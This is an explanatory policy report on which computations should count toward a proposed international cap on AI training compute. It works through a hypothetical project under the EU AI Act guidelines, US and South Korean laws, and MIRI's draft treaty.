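# What counts against a training-compute cap: accounting rules for an international limit on AI training

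## What a training-compute cap is and what has to be counted

A training-compute cap is a proposed rule of international law under which nobody may train an AI model with more than a fixed number of arithmetic operations. No such treaty is in force, though drafts exist. Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, proposed a ban above 10^24 operations. The same figure appears in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a longer draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, also assumed a cap on training compute when asking how states might eventually relax or leave such an agreement.

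A training-compute cap such as 10^24 operations is precise only if the parties to the treaty agree which work counts toward the total. Developers use chips for many kinds of work while making a model, and the parties might disagree about which kinds to include.

### How developers make a model

Today's language models are neural networks, which pass information through layers of simple processing units. A number called a weight, or parameter, sets the strength of each connection between units. Engineers describe a model's size by its number of parameters, so a 7-billion-parameter model has 7 billion adjustable numbers. During training, the model processes text as tokens (words or fragments of words) and predicts what comes next, and an algorithm then adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error.

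The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, divides model training into stages. In the first, pre-training, developers use tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months to train a model on a very large and varied body of data. This produces a base model with broad general knowledge. Everything developers do to the weights afterwards is post-training. In fine-tuning, they train the base model further on a narrower set of examples, such as a large collection of radiological images. In reinforcement learning, the model produces attempts at a task, known as rollouts. A person, a program or another model scores them, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Software can score attempts at mathematics and computer code automatically by checking the answers.

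Post-training can now account for a sizable share of a model's training compute. It used to be a small addition, and older discussions of compute often treat it that way. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) put post-training at about 20% of the compute budget for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model. They remarked that a year earlier they would probably not have expected such a shift.

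Developers can also build on models that already exist. Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. *Towards Resource-Efficient LLMs* (2026) describes a version in which the teacher answers a set of prompts once and the developer fine-tunes students of several sizes on those stored answers. Merging combines the weights of two or more models into one. Erben and colleagues explain that a developer may average snapshots from a single training run or join models trained on quite different data. Nearly all the compute behind a merged model goes into training the original models, because averaging their weights takes very little arithmetic.

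Inference is running a trained model without changing its weights. It is used in training as well as in answering customers' questions after a chatbot's release, which is the use people usually associate with it. A teacher model performs inference when it writes data for a student model, and so does a model generating rollouts during reinforcement learning. A good deal of computation is therefore done only for training even though it changes no weights when it runs, and much of the disagreement over counting rules concerns this kind of computation.

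### FLOP and the cost of a training run

Training compute is usually measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of the kind of number that computers use for fractions. FLOP measures an amount of compute, while FLOP per second measures a chip's speed, and the two are easy to confuse in print. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in *The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology*, likens the amount of compute to the distance a car has travelled. A cap limits the total amount of compute, regardless of how fast the chips run.

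*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) gives a short formula that approximates training compute fairly well for most language models. Let P be the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens.

Processing a token begins with a forward pass, in which data flow through the network's layers to produce a prediction. The network multiplies each weight by an incoming value and adds the product to a running sum. That makes two operations per parameter, or about 2P operations per token for a model with P parameters.

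Learning from the token also requires a backward pass, in which the algorithm works back from the error through the layers. It needs two results at each layer. One is how the error would change with the layer's weights, which shows how to adjust them. The other is how the error would change with the layer's inputs, which the algorithm needs in order to continue to the layer before. Each calculation costs about as much as the forward pass did, as *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (2021) sets out, so the backward pass takes about 4P per token. Over D tokens the training compute C comes to:

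C ≈ 2PD + 4PD = 6PD

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, used the same reasoning. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) applied the same convention to both pre-training and fine-tuning.

The formula leaves some things out, chiefly part of the attention mechanism, through which a model relates the tokens of a passage to one another and whose cost rises with the length of the passage. In practice the omission is usually small. For Llama 3.1 405B, a model from Meta, Erben and colleagues compared the short formula, which gives 3.8×10^25 FLOP, with a detailed calculation, which gives 4.06×10^25. The gap is about 6%. (Some models use only a fraction of their parameters for any one token, and P then stands for that fraction. Developers can also estimate compute from their chips and running time.)

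Generating text needs no backward pass, so it takes about 2P operations per token, a third of what learning from the same token takes. For reinforcement learning, Shen and colleagues count 2P per token for generating a rollout and 6P for learning from it. In their set-up, a reference model, which is a copy against which the algorithm compares the model in training, also reads each rollout, for another 2P. A treaty that counted only the learning step would therefore leave out 4P of the total 10P per token.

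### Why the limit falls on compute

Advocates of a cap worry about what models can do, so a limit on capabilities might seem more natural than one on compute. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has called for developers to agree on common capability limits. Fauchet (2026) supported that call in a *Newsweek* opinion piece, *The AI race needs global rules, not voluntary promises*, and asked what exactly the limits would be and how anyone would measure them.

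The main difficulty is timing. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* argues that a developer learns what a model can do only after training it, when it may be too late to contain the model. By contrast, the developer can estimate training compute as 6PD before the run begins, because it chooses P and D in advance. Erben and colleagues add that outsiders, such as the companies that rent out chips, might be able to check the figure without seeing the developer's trade secrets.

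Compute also tracks capability, though loosely. Kaplan and colleagues trained language models of many sizes and found that loss, a measure of error in predicting text, fell smoothly as compute grew. In their fit for the best use of a given compute budget, loss varies with compute to the power of about −0.05, so ten times the compute lowers loss by roughly 11%. The relationship between prediction error and practical ability is much less regular.

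The compute needed for a given level of capability also falls over time. Machine Intelligence Research Institute staff cite an estimate that it falls about threefold each year, and they suspect that the recent pace is faster. At a threefold rate, after three years a run of 10^24 FLOP would match one that originally took 2.7×10^25 FLOP. Their draft therefore also restricts research into better algorithms. Finke assumes a cap on compute alone and accepts that AI would keep improving under it. These weaknesses also affect the counting rules. If the treaty limits compute only as a stand-in for capability, the case for counting an operation depends largely on whether it makes the model more capable.

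### A cap and a trigger threshold

Most compute figures in public debate are trigger thresholds, above which training stays lawful but legal duties begin. The best-known is in the European Union's AI Act, which presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has high-impact capabilities. The model's provider must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model and report serious incidents. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* recommends using compute this way, as a filter to pick out models for closer examination.

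A training-compute cap prohibits AI training above a set amount of compute. Miotti's draft combines a cap with a lower threshold that triggers regulation. States would regulate developers and require safeguards above a "Danger Threshold" of 10^21 FLOP, and would have to prohibit the development, possession and use of systems above a "Moratorium Threshold" of 10^24 FLOP. MIRI's draft similarly requires declaration, advance approval and monitoring for training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, and prohibits larger runs.

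Vague wording does limited harm in a compute threshold that only triggers regulatory duties. A developer that overcounts files an unnecessary report. One that undercounts may avoid those duties for a while, but under the AI Act the authorities can still classify a model as posing systemic risk when its compute is below the threshold. Erben and colleagues were therefore not much concerned by an overestimate that turned a run of 2×10^25 FLOP into one of 4×10^25, since such thresholds work in orders of magnitude.

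Under a cap, the same factor of two can determine whether a project complies with the treaty or violates it. A violation would also have consequences for the developer's government. Finke expects the main penalty to be damage to the state's reputation, with sanctions or a referral to the United Nations Security Council as further possibilities. MIRI's draft allows for escalation from diplomatic pressure and sanctions to active disruption of the offending project. A government accused of a violation would have strong reason to contest the arithmetic. Developers would have reason to plan their largest runs just below the limit, where a single disputed item can determine whether a run exceeds it.

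Existing texts and practices give negotiators limited help. Miotti's draft bases its thresholds on the compute "required to develop" a system, and defines compute broadly enough to include the resources for running one, but it has no rule for failed experiments or for work by other models. There is also no common technical standard. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* reports that estimates of training compute typically cover only the final pre-training run. This may be good enough for comparing models, but a treaty that adopted the same practice would leave every later stage of training uncounted.

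### An example project

Suppose a developer in a state that has accepted a cap of 10^24 FLOP wants to pre-train a model with 7 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. By the formula, pre-training takes 6.3×10^23 FLOP. This is a realistic size, since *It's All Training* (2026) cites 7.2×10^23 FLOP for Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta.

One trillion of the 15 trillion tokens are private data generated by a teacher, a 70-billion-parameter model. The developer trained the teacher before the treaty using 6.3×10^24 FLOP, more than six times the cap. The developer may still use it if the treaty resembles MIRI's draft, which lets people keep models from before the agreement. Generating the data requires only forward passes, but the teacher is ten times the size of the student, so this takes 1.4×10^23 FLOP.

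The developer then trains the model with reinforcement learning. The model generates 5 trillion tokens of rollouts, and the developer selects 1 trillion of them for the learning step. For simplicity, the project has no reference model and uses negligible compute for scoring.

Along the way, the developer starts and abandons several versions of the model, using 3×10^23 FLOP. Abandoned work on this scale is plausible. *It's All Training* includes a ledger for SYNTH, a synthetic training dataset, in which only about 6,145 of the 16,044 chip-hours went into producing the final data and the rest went into exploratory work. The ledger covers a dataset and a fairly small project, so the proportion may not hold for large training runs, but it shows that counting only the final product can miss most of the compute used.

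The last item is the recomputation of activations, the intermediate results from the forward pass that the backward pass needs. Storing activations takes a great deal of memory, so a developer short of memory can discard them and calculate them again when they are needed. *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* explains that this adds one more forward pass. That is 2PD, or 2.1×10^23 FLOP here. A developer with more memory could skip this extra computation and get an equally capable model.

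| Item | Calculation | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training the model | 6 × 7×10^9 × 15×10^12 | 6.3×10^23 |
| Training the teacher, before the treaty | given | 6.3×10^24 |
| Teacher writes 1 trillion tokens | 2 × 70×10^9 × 1×10^12 | 1.4×10^23 |
| Reinforcement learning: generating 5 trillion tokens | 2 × 7×10^9 × 5×10^12 | 7×10^22 |
| Reinforcement learning: learning from 1 trillion tokens | 6 × 7×10^9 × 1×10^12 | 4.2×10^22 |
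| Abandoned branches | given | 3×10^23 |
| Recomputing activations | 2 × 7×10^9 × 15×10^12 | 2.1×10^23 |

Developers can keep accounts of this kind. *Thomson* (2026), a technical report on a family of language models, breaks training compute down by stage under the European Commission's guidelines, and separately notes the 32 chips that ran scoring models during each stage of reinforcement learning for the smaller model. But an itemised account does not settle which entries belong in the total. Pre-training plainly belongs, but the rules must also specify whether to count the teacher model's text generation and, if so, the teacher's own training. The same question arises for rollouts that the model never learned from, branches that the developer discarded, and arithmetic repeated only to save memory.

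## How laws in force and a draft treaty define training compute

No law in force caps training compute, but several use it as a trigger threshold, so their drafters had to define, at least roughly, what the total includes. The European Union's guidance is the most detailed. Its officials have published a list of what developers must count and what they may leave out, which is specific enough to apply to the example project line by line. The American and South Korean definitions are a sentence or two long. MIRI's draft treaty has its own definitions, written for a prohibition, which can produce a different result for the same project.

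### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP applies to the "cumulative amount of computation" used to train a model, according to the European Commission's *Article 51*, a consolidated text from July 2026. *Recital 111*, an explanatory paragraph at the front of the Act, partly explains what "cumulative" means. The total covers whatever a developer does before deployment to make the model more capable. The recital's examples are fine-tuning, pre-training and the generation of synthetic data. By including synthetic data generation, European legislators decided early on to count some inference. The recital's words "such as" leave the list open to other activities.

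The European Commission, which enforces this part of the Act, set out rules for counting training compute in an annex to its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025). Developers should generally count all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities. They should always count compute that directly contributes to changes in the weights.

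When a developer trains on synthetic data that the public cannot access, it must count the forward passes that generated the data, including data it later threw away. If a model writes 100 samples and the developer trains on the best 10, all 100 count, because the developer needed the full set to find the 10. A developer that merges several models, or begins training from another model's weights, must also add the compute used to train those models.

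The annex also lists examples of compute that developers may leave out:

- generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible;
- purely diagnostic work, such as evaluations and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke harmful behaviour);
- work that improves the model only through what people learn from it, such as research into more efficient training, or failed experiments in data generation whose results the developer discards;
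- training the parent models used in distillation;
- training auxiliary models, such as reward models and value functions (which estimate how well an attempt is likely to turn out);
- recomputing activations to save memory.

Some of these exclusions follow from the general rule, because neither evaluating a model nor repeating arithmetic to save memory makes the model more capable. Others are harder to reconcile with it. The Commission excludes public synthetic data because developers may be unable to tell it apart from other public data. It gives no reason for excluding the training compute of distillation parents, although training the parent contributes to what the student can do. Together with the instruction on existing weights, this exclusion oddly means that a developer counts all of another model's training compute if it starts from that model's weights, but none if it trains on that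 model's outputs.

The exclusion for auxiliary models also covers only their training. The annex does not address the compute used to run a reward model to score rollouts. That compute contributes to capabilities, so it probably counts under the general rule.

The Commission uses two definitions of training compute. A provider uses the cumulative count when assessing whether its model passes 10^25 FLOP. For models below that level, training compute means only the compute that directly contributes to weight updates. Providers need this narrower figure because the Commission also treats 10^23 FLOP, together with an ability to generate language, images or video, as a sign that a model is "general-purpose". (The consultation draft had set that mark at 10^22, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the two versions.) The same model can therefore have two correct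 totals under the guidelines, depending on which threshold the provider is checking.

The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission will base its enforcement on them, and it has been able to impose fines since August 2026. The Commission approved the content of a draft in July 2025 and has since published the text in all 24 official languages, still dated 18 July 2025. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a law firm's update, dates the guidelines to 28 April 2026 in one place and 18 July 2026 in another. It describes no change to the counting rules, so neither date is good evidence of a revision.

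The 10^25 threshold has attracted more controversy than the list. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany wanted a higher figure to ease the burden on local firms. Experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. The Commission can change the threshold by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that it adopts itself. A review of the threshold was among its priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), which drew on press reports of an internal note. Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) noted that by April the Commission had not committed to an update, even though observers expected tens of models to pass the threshold within months. The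 consolidated text of July 2026 still sets the threshold at 10^25.

### The Commission's rule applied to the example project

Suppose a treaty set a cap of 10^24 FLOP and adopted the Commission's cumulative count unchanged. The example project from the previous section would be counted as follows.

| Item | Treatment under the Commission's rule | FLOP counted |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training the model | Counted: changes the weights | 6.3×10^23 |
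| Teacher writes 1 trillion private tokens | Counted: private synthetic data | 1.4×10^23 |
| Generating 5 trillion tokens of rollouts | Counted: contributes to capabilities, discards included | 7×10^22 |
| Learning from 1 trillion tokens of rollouts | Counted: changes the weights | 4.2×10^22 |
| Training the teacher | Left out: distillation parent | 0 |
| Abandoned branches | Left out: only people learned from them | 0 |
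| Recomputing activations | Left out by name | 0 |
| **Total** | | **8.82×10^23** |

The project stays about 12% under the cap, which is a thin margin because the guidelines allow estimates to be off by up to 30%.

Two of these entries need interpretation. The annex does not mention rollouts, but they closely resemble the Commission's example of private samples, so the rejected attempts should count too. Leaving out the 4 trillion discarded tokens would lower the total by 5.6×10^22 FLOP. The abandoned branches can be left out only if nothing from them survives in the final model. If the developer averaged their weights into it, the instruction on existing weights would add their 3×10^23 FLOP. The total would rise to 1.18×10^24 FLOP, which exceeds the cap.

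The exclusion for public synthetic data could lead the developer to publish the teacher's trillion tokens. Publication would reduce its counted total to 7.42×10^23 FLOP without changing the operations already performed or the model. The developer could then use the 1.4×10^23 FLOP it had freed to pre-train on a further 3.3 trillion tokens. Few companies would give away valuable data just to postpone paperwork under the AI Act, but they might well do so under a cap, where compute is scarce. Publication would also let every other developer train on the same data without counting the compute used to make it.

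### State, federal and South Korean definitions

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, imposes transparency duties on developers of "frontier models", which are broadly trained, general models that took more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations to train. The total must include the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that the developer applies to an earlier model, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI legislation.

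Under this wording, a developer cannot avoid the threshold by stopping just short of 10^26 operations and then continuing to train the same model under another name. The wording also expressly counts reinforcement learning, which recital 111 does not. But California's legislators did not define "material modifications" of a model, and they did not mention synthetic data, merged weights, abandoned runs or recomputed activations. The phrase "shall include" sets a minimum, so a developer cannot assume that anything unlisted is excluded.

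SB 53 also counts compute separately for the model and the developer. A model's total includes the original training run, no matter who carried it out. But a person counts as a frontier developer only if that person has used, or intends to use, enough compute on the model to pass the threshold. A small firm that fine-tunes another company's very large model could therefore have a frontier model without being a frontier developer. This makes sense for a law that aims to spare small firms, but a cap that used the same test could let many firms each add a little training to a model that none of them could lawfully have built alone.

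SB 53 had two well-known predecessors. The first, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023, required reports on models trained with more than 10^26 operations but left it unclear whether fine-tuning counted. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The second was California's SB 1047. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a law firm's summary, describes it as a stricter version of SB 53 that the governor vetoed.

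New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, set a spending threshold for distilled models, although this approach may not have lasted. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), another law firm's account, the Act covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It also covered smaller models if the developer had spent at least $5 million distilling them from a frontier model. The Act could therefore cover a distilled model without regulators having to work out how much of the frontier model's compute to charge to it.

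Amendments to New York's RAISE Act, signed in March 2026, take effect on 1 January 2027. They align the Act with California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* adds that they change the test for a "large frontier developer" from compute to revenue. California's definition has no distillation clause, so New York's may not have survived the amendments.

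Representative Jay Obernolte's *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would set a federal threshold of 10^26 operations. Obernolte had released a much broader discussion draft, *The Great American AI Act* (2026), in June. The FRONTIER Act's counting rule is close to California's, except that it refers to any other "substantial modification" where California has "material modifications". The bill defines a substantial modification as a significant change in how the developer *deploys* a model, such as releasing its weights or adding a feature. The term therefore covers releasing weights, which uses no training compute, but would seem to exclude a merger of two models that leaves deployment unchanged, however much compute went into the merged model. The bill would give a Commerce Department official 180 days to write criteria for what qualifies, which might resolve the problem.

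South Korea's AI Basic Act has applied since January 2026. It places safety duties on those responsible for AI systems whose cumulative training compute reaches a threshold that the government sets by decree, currently 10^26 FLOP. European law also uses the word "cumulative", which suggests that later training stages count. The word alone does not establish whether the compute used for a teacher model's text generation or a discarded rollout counts too.

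### MIRI's draft treaty

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* starts from the training run, whereas the AI Act and SB 53 start from the model. Its treaty text defines a training run as any computational process that optimises a model's parameters through gradient-based or other learning methods. This includes pre-training, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, as well as large searches for the best training settings if they update parameters along the way.

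The draft divides training runs into pre-training and post-training. Pre-training first optimises the parameters on large datasets, before any adaptation to particular tasks. Post-training is any later run, including all further training of models that existed before the agreement. The general limit is 10^24 FLOP, but the limit for post-training runs is 10^23 FLOP. Monitoring starts at 10^22 FLOP for both.

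The tighter limit exists because models trained before the agreement may have used far more compute than the treaty would allow, as the teacher in the example project did. A post-training run on that teacher could add at most 10^23 FLOP, or 1.6% of the compute used to train it. Among real models, the drafters put DeepSeek-R1 at about 4×10^24 FLOP and gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, at about 5×10^24, both several times the limit for new training.

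The example project fares worse under these definitions than under the Commission's rule. Pre-training is well within its limit at 6.3×10^23 FLOP, or 8.4×10^23 with recomputed activations. Generating the teacher's text changes no parameters, so it appears to fall outside the definition. Each abandoned branch would be a separate run with its own limit. In reinforcement learning, the learning step takes 4.2×10^22 FLOP, less than half the draft's post-training limit, but adding the generation of rollouts brings the total to 1.12×10^23 FLOP, which is over the limit.

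The definition does not explicitly say whether rollouts belong to the run. It is probably best read as including them, since the draft names reinforcement learning as a kind of training run and the process cannot work without generating attempts. A developer could reply that the process "optimises parameters" only during the learning step, and that generating text is ordinary inference, which the draft deliberately allows. Parties to a treaty with this wording could disagree in good faith about whether the example project was legal.

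### What a cap would have to settle

| Text | Status | Threshold or limit | Counted expressly | Left open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with Commission guidelines | In force | Duties above 10^25 FLOP | Weight updates, private synthetic data with its discards, training behind merged or reused weights | Rollouts, running reward models |
| California SB 53 | In force | Duties above 10^26 operations | Original run, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, other material modifications | Synthetic data, merged weights, abandoned runs, recomputation |
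| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Takes effect January 2027 | Aligned with California; extra duties depend on revenue | Aligned with California | Future of the distillation clause |
| South Korea AI Basic Act | In force | Duties from 10^26 FLOP | "Cumulative" training compute | Which operations are cumulative |
| US FRONTIER Act | Bill, text of July 2026 | Duties above 10^26 operations | Original run, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, other substantial modifications | As in California, plus the meaning of "substantial modification" |
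| MIRI draft treaty | Proposal | No run above 10^24 FLOP; no post-training run above 10^23 | Every process that optimises parameters | Rollouts |

The gaps in the trigger laws could make it unclear whether a project had exceeded a cap. If negotiators copied California's sentence into a treaty with a limit of 10^24 FLOP, the example project would comply on one defensible reading and exceed the limit on another. The narrow reading counts only pre-training and the learning step of reinforcement learning, for a total of 6.7×10^23 FLOP. A stricter government could argue that computing "for" reinforcement learning includes generating the rollouts, that computing for the original run includes generating its training data, and that recomputed activations count like any other operations. Its total would be 1.09×10^24 FLOP.

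Domestic law has ways of dealing with such disputes that a treaty may lack. The Commission warns that its list of exclusions may change as technology evolves and that each case will need to be assessed individually. European developers can accept this because one authority issues the guidance and one court makes the final decision. Two rival governments are unlikely to let each other decide alone what the list means. The treaty would need its own full list, a body with the power to rule on new cases, or, more likely, both.

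Several of the Commission's exclusions also depend on why a developer performed a computation. An evaluation is exempt if it is "purely diagnostic", but developers often evaluate many versions of a model to choose which one to train further, and those evaluations help improve the final model. A failed experiment is exempt if the developer discards the results, which outsiders would have to confirm from internal records. The Commission can demand such records from a company that wants to sell in Europe. An inspector from a rival state would find them harder to obtain, particularly at a military laboratory.

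California's SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend each year whether to update the law's definition of a frontier model, with the first report due by 1 January 2027. The department must consider whether a developer can tell in advance that the law will apply to it, how complex that determination is, and whether parties other than the developer can verify it.

The trigger laws are also a poor model for revising a cap. The FRONTIER Act would allow officials to raise its threshold but not lower it, and France and Germany have likewise pushed for a higher threshold in Europe. That suits a law meant to single out the largest developers as the industry grows, but parties to a cap might need to lower the limit as algorithms improve. MIRI's draft agreement allows changes to its thresholds after it takes effect. Each reduction would leave a smaller margin for disputed items,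 and some projects that were legal when they began could exceed the limit before they finished.

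## The view that only the final model's own training should count

Many disputes over a training-compute cap would disappear if the total covered only the training of the final model. Developers would count the computation that adjusted the final weights, but not the computation used for models that generated training data, rollouts the model never learned from, or failed experiments. Leading AI companies have argued for something close to this rule in debates over trigger thresholds, which determine who must report to a regulator. Their arguments may not apply to a prohibition.

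### The Frontier Model Forum's principles

The fullest statement of the narrow view is the *Issue Brief* on measuring training compute from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body formed by major AI developers. The Forum would prefer thresholds based directly on what models can do, but it accepts training compute as a substitute until better measures mature. Most of the brief's principles follow from this position. If compute stands in for capability, developers should not count operations that add no capability.

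The Forum therefore excludes recomputed activations, which save memory without improving the model. It also excludes discarded versions and branches, because the final model does not "explicitly" include information from them. Developers do learn from failed versions which data and settings work, and they use this knowledge in the version they keep, but the Forum treats it as separate from the model. The European Commission's guidelines take largely the same approach.

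Another principle covers what counts as a single model. If a developer joins several independently trained models and then trains the combination further as a whole, the Forum treats it as one model "with all the resulting computation". If the models only work side by side, as when a separate safety filter screens a chatbot's answers, the Forum counts each one's computation separately.

The Forum lets developers calculate compute with a formula based on the model's design, such as 6PD, or by multiplying the chip-days they used by the chip's peak speed. It considers the formula more precise and suggests the chip method mainly for a first assessment. Chips rarely reach their peak speed, so the chip method tends to overestimate. If the chips ran at half their peak speed, it would put the example project's pre-training at 1.26×10^24 FLOP, twice the true figure and over the cap. An overestimate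 does no harm in a first assessment, since a developer whose overestimate is below a threshold need not calculate further. A cap would have to specify which method prevails when the two disagree.

Developers may also use approximations that change the total by less than 5%, such as ignoring minor components of the network. This is much stricter than the 30% margin in the Commission's guidelines. Even so, 5% of a 10^24 FLOP cap is 5×10^22 FLOP, slightly more than the example project uses for the entire learning step of reinforcement learning.

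The last principle applies only to reporting. When several variants of one model exceed a threshold, the Forum would have the developer report only the best one in each period, for example six months. This spares the developer from assessing dozens of similar models. The principle has no obvious use under a cap, where every variant above the limit would be illegal.

The Forum does not mention synthetic data, distillation or rollouts. A developer following its principles could therefore defend any total for the example project from 6.7×10^23 FLOP, which excludes the generated text, to 8.8×10^23 FLOP, which includes it.

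### Industry objections to counting synthetic data

In *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, Microsoft asked the Commission to drop the requirement to track the compute used to generate synthetic data. According to the German parliament's lobbying register (*EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz (KI Verordnung)*, 2025), Microsoft's German subsidiary sent the comments to the economy ministry in June 2025, a month before the Commission issued its guidelines.

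Microsoft argued that the compute spent generating data has no direct connection to the data a model finally trains on. It said that developers rarely use a whole synthetic dataset and that isolating the compute behind the portion they do use is "technically infeasible".

The Commission kept the requirement for private data, but its rule largely avoids the difficulty Microsoft described, because discarded samples count too and a developer does not need to trace which ones survived. The calculation is simple for a developer that runs its own teacher and logs the number of tokens. The compute ledger for the SYNTH dataset also shows that at least one small project could separate the compute used to produce its final data from the compute used for exploratory work. Microsoft's objection is more persuasive when a developer buys data from another company or uses generated text that several teams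 have built up over years.

Confidentiality is another concern. In *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, also from 2025, Microsoft opposed a duty to document the methods and models used to generate synthetic data, partly because doing so could reveal trade secrets. Companies and governments would probably worry more about confidentiality under a treaty, because inspectors might come from a rival state.

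The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, objected to compute thresholds altogether rather than arguing for a narrow count. It called them arbitrary and asked for a test based on a model's core capabilities (BSA, 2025). Microsoft also considers capability evaluations the best measure, but it supports compute as an imperfect indicator for now.

### Arguments for a narrow count

The EU AI Office's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines to clarify the scope* (2025) defended training compute as "currently the best metric for legal certainty", partly because it combines a model's size and the amount of its training data in one number. That number is easiest to calculate when only the model's own training counts. For the example project, this narrow count requires only the model's parameter count, the number of pre-training tokens and the number of tokens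 it was trained on in reinforcement learning. The Commission's cumulative count also requires the size of the teacher, the amount of text it generated and the number of rollout tokens, and real projects may use many teachers.

Some of those figures may belong to other companies. The *Consultation Response* (2025) from AFME, a trade body for Europe's financial markets, points out that firms modifying a model must rely on what the original provider tells them, and that many providers do not disclose their compute. A narrow count would remove this dependence for a firm that only trains on someone else's text, but not for one that builds on someone else's weights, unless the rule also ignored the original training.

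A developer can also calculate the narrow total in advance. The European Commission expects providers to estimate their compute before the large pre-training run begins, because they have planned and allocated their chips by then. A provider whose estimate proves too low must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will pass the threshold. Under a cap, a developer that made the same mistake would have to stop training, perhaps after spending most of its budget.

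Predictability therefore matters more under a cap than under a trigger threshold, and this may be the best argument for the narrow view. Developers don't plan how many experiments will fail, so if abandoned branches counted, early failures could leave a developer with too little allowance to finish the model.

Supporters of a narrow count can also argue that it avoids counting the same work toward several models. Suppose ten developers each train a student on the teacher's trillion tokens. Generating those tokens took 1.4×10^23 FLOP, but a rule that counted all of it toward every student would record ten times as much. This would be a serious flaw in a rule that limited a country's total compute. It matters less if the cap applies to each model separately, since all ten students benefit from the same text and their totals don't need to add up to the number of operations performed. The narrow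 count also counts some work more than once, because every variant of a base model includes the same pre-training.

Finally, a narrow count does not discourage useful work that does not change the final model's weights. Developers can test a model for dangerous behaviour, run small experiments or save memory without using up their allowance. A broad count could make developers split their allowance between safety evaluations and training, although the Commission avoids this by exempting purely diagnostic work.

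Microsoft's own example concerns safety training. It warned that if later modifications add to the original total, a developer just below a threshold might avoid minor safety changes to stay there. Even a narrow count would include safety training, because it changes the weights, but it usually takes little compute. Fine-tuning the example model on a billion tokens would take 4.2×10^19 FLOP, about 0.004% of the cap. A treaty could deal with the problem by reserving a small allowance for changes after the main training, without exempting any other kind of work.

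### The example project under the strictest narrow rule

The strictest version of the rule counts only the forward and backward passes that update the final model's weights. In the example project, pre-training and the learning step of reinforcement learning total 6.72×10^23 FLOP, about a third below the cap.

After the treaty takes effect, the developer performs 1.39×10^24 FLOP on the project, including generating the teacher's text, all the rollouts, the abandoned branches and the recomputation. The narrow count therefore covers 48% of the work. Most of the rest is recomputation and abandoned branches. The teacher's text and the rollouts are harder to justify excluding, because the model trains on the text and the best rollouts. Together they take 2.1×10^23 FLOP, nearly a third as much as the narrow total.

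### Moving work into exempt categories

The main objection to a narrow count is that developers would move work to whatever it leaves out. Suppose the developer in the example generates 50 trillion tokens of rollouts instead of 5 trillion, but still trains on only the best trillion. The additional rollouts take 6.3×10^23 FLOP, as much as all of pre-training, yet the counted total stays at 6.72×10^23. The model now learns from the best 2% of its attempts instead of the best 20%. The benefit would depend on the task and would probably diminish as the number of attempts grew, but a developer with spare chips and no other legal use for them would have good reason to try.

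This was a smaller problem when pre-training dominated. *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, by the research group Epoch AI, puts pre-training at 90–99% of training compute when European legislators drafted the AI Act. Developers have since come to rely on distillation, synthetic data, reward models and training for reasoning, which can use a lot of compute that regulators often don't count. In the example project, pre-training is only 71% of the total under the Commission's rule.

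The research institute FIZ Karlsruhe raised a similar concern in its reply to the Commission's consultation, noting that distillation can greatly improve a model without adding directly to that model's own compute. It also mentioned retrieval-augmented generation, in which software finds relevant documents and adds them to the user's prompt. This improves answers without further training, so even a very broad count of training compute would not reflect the improvement.

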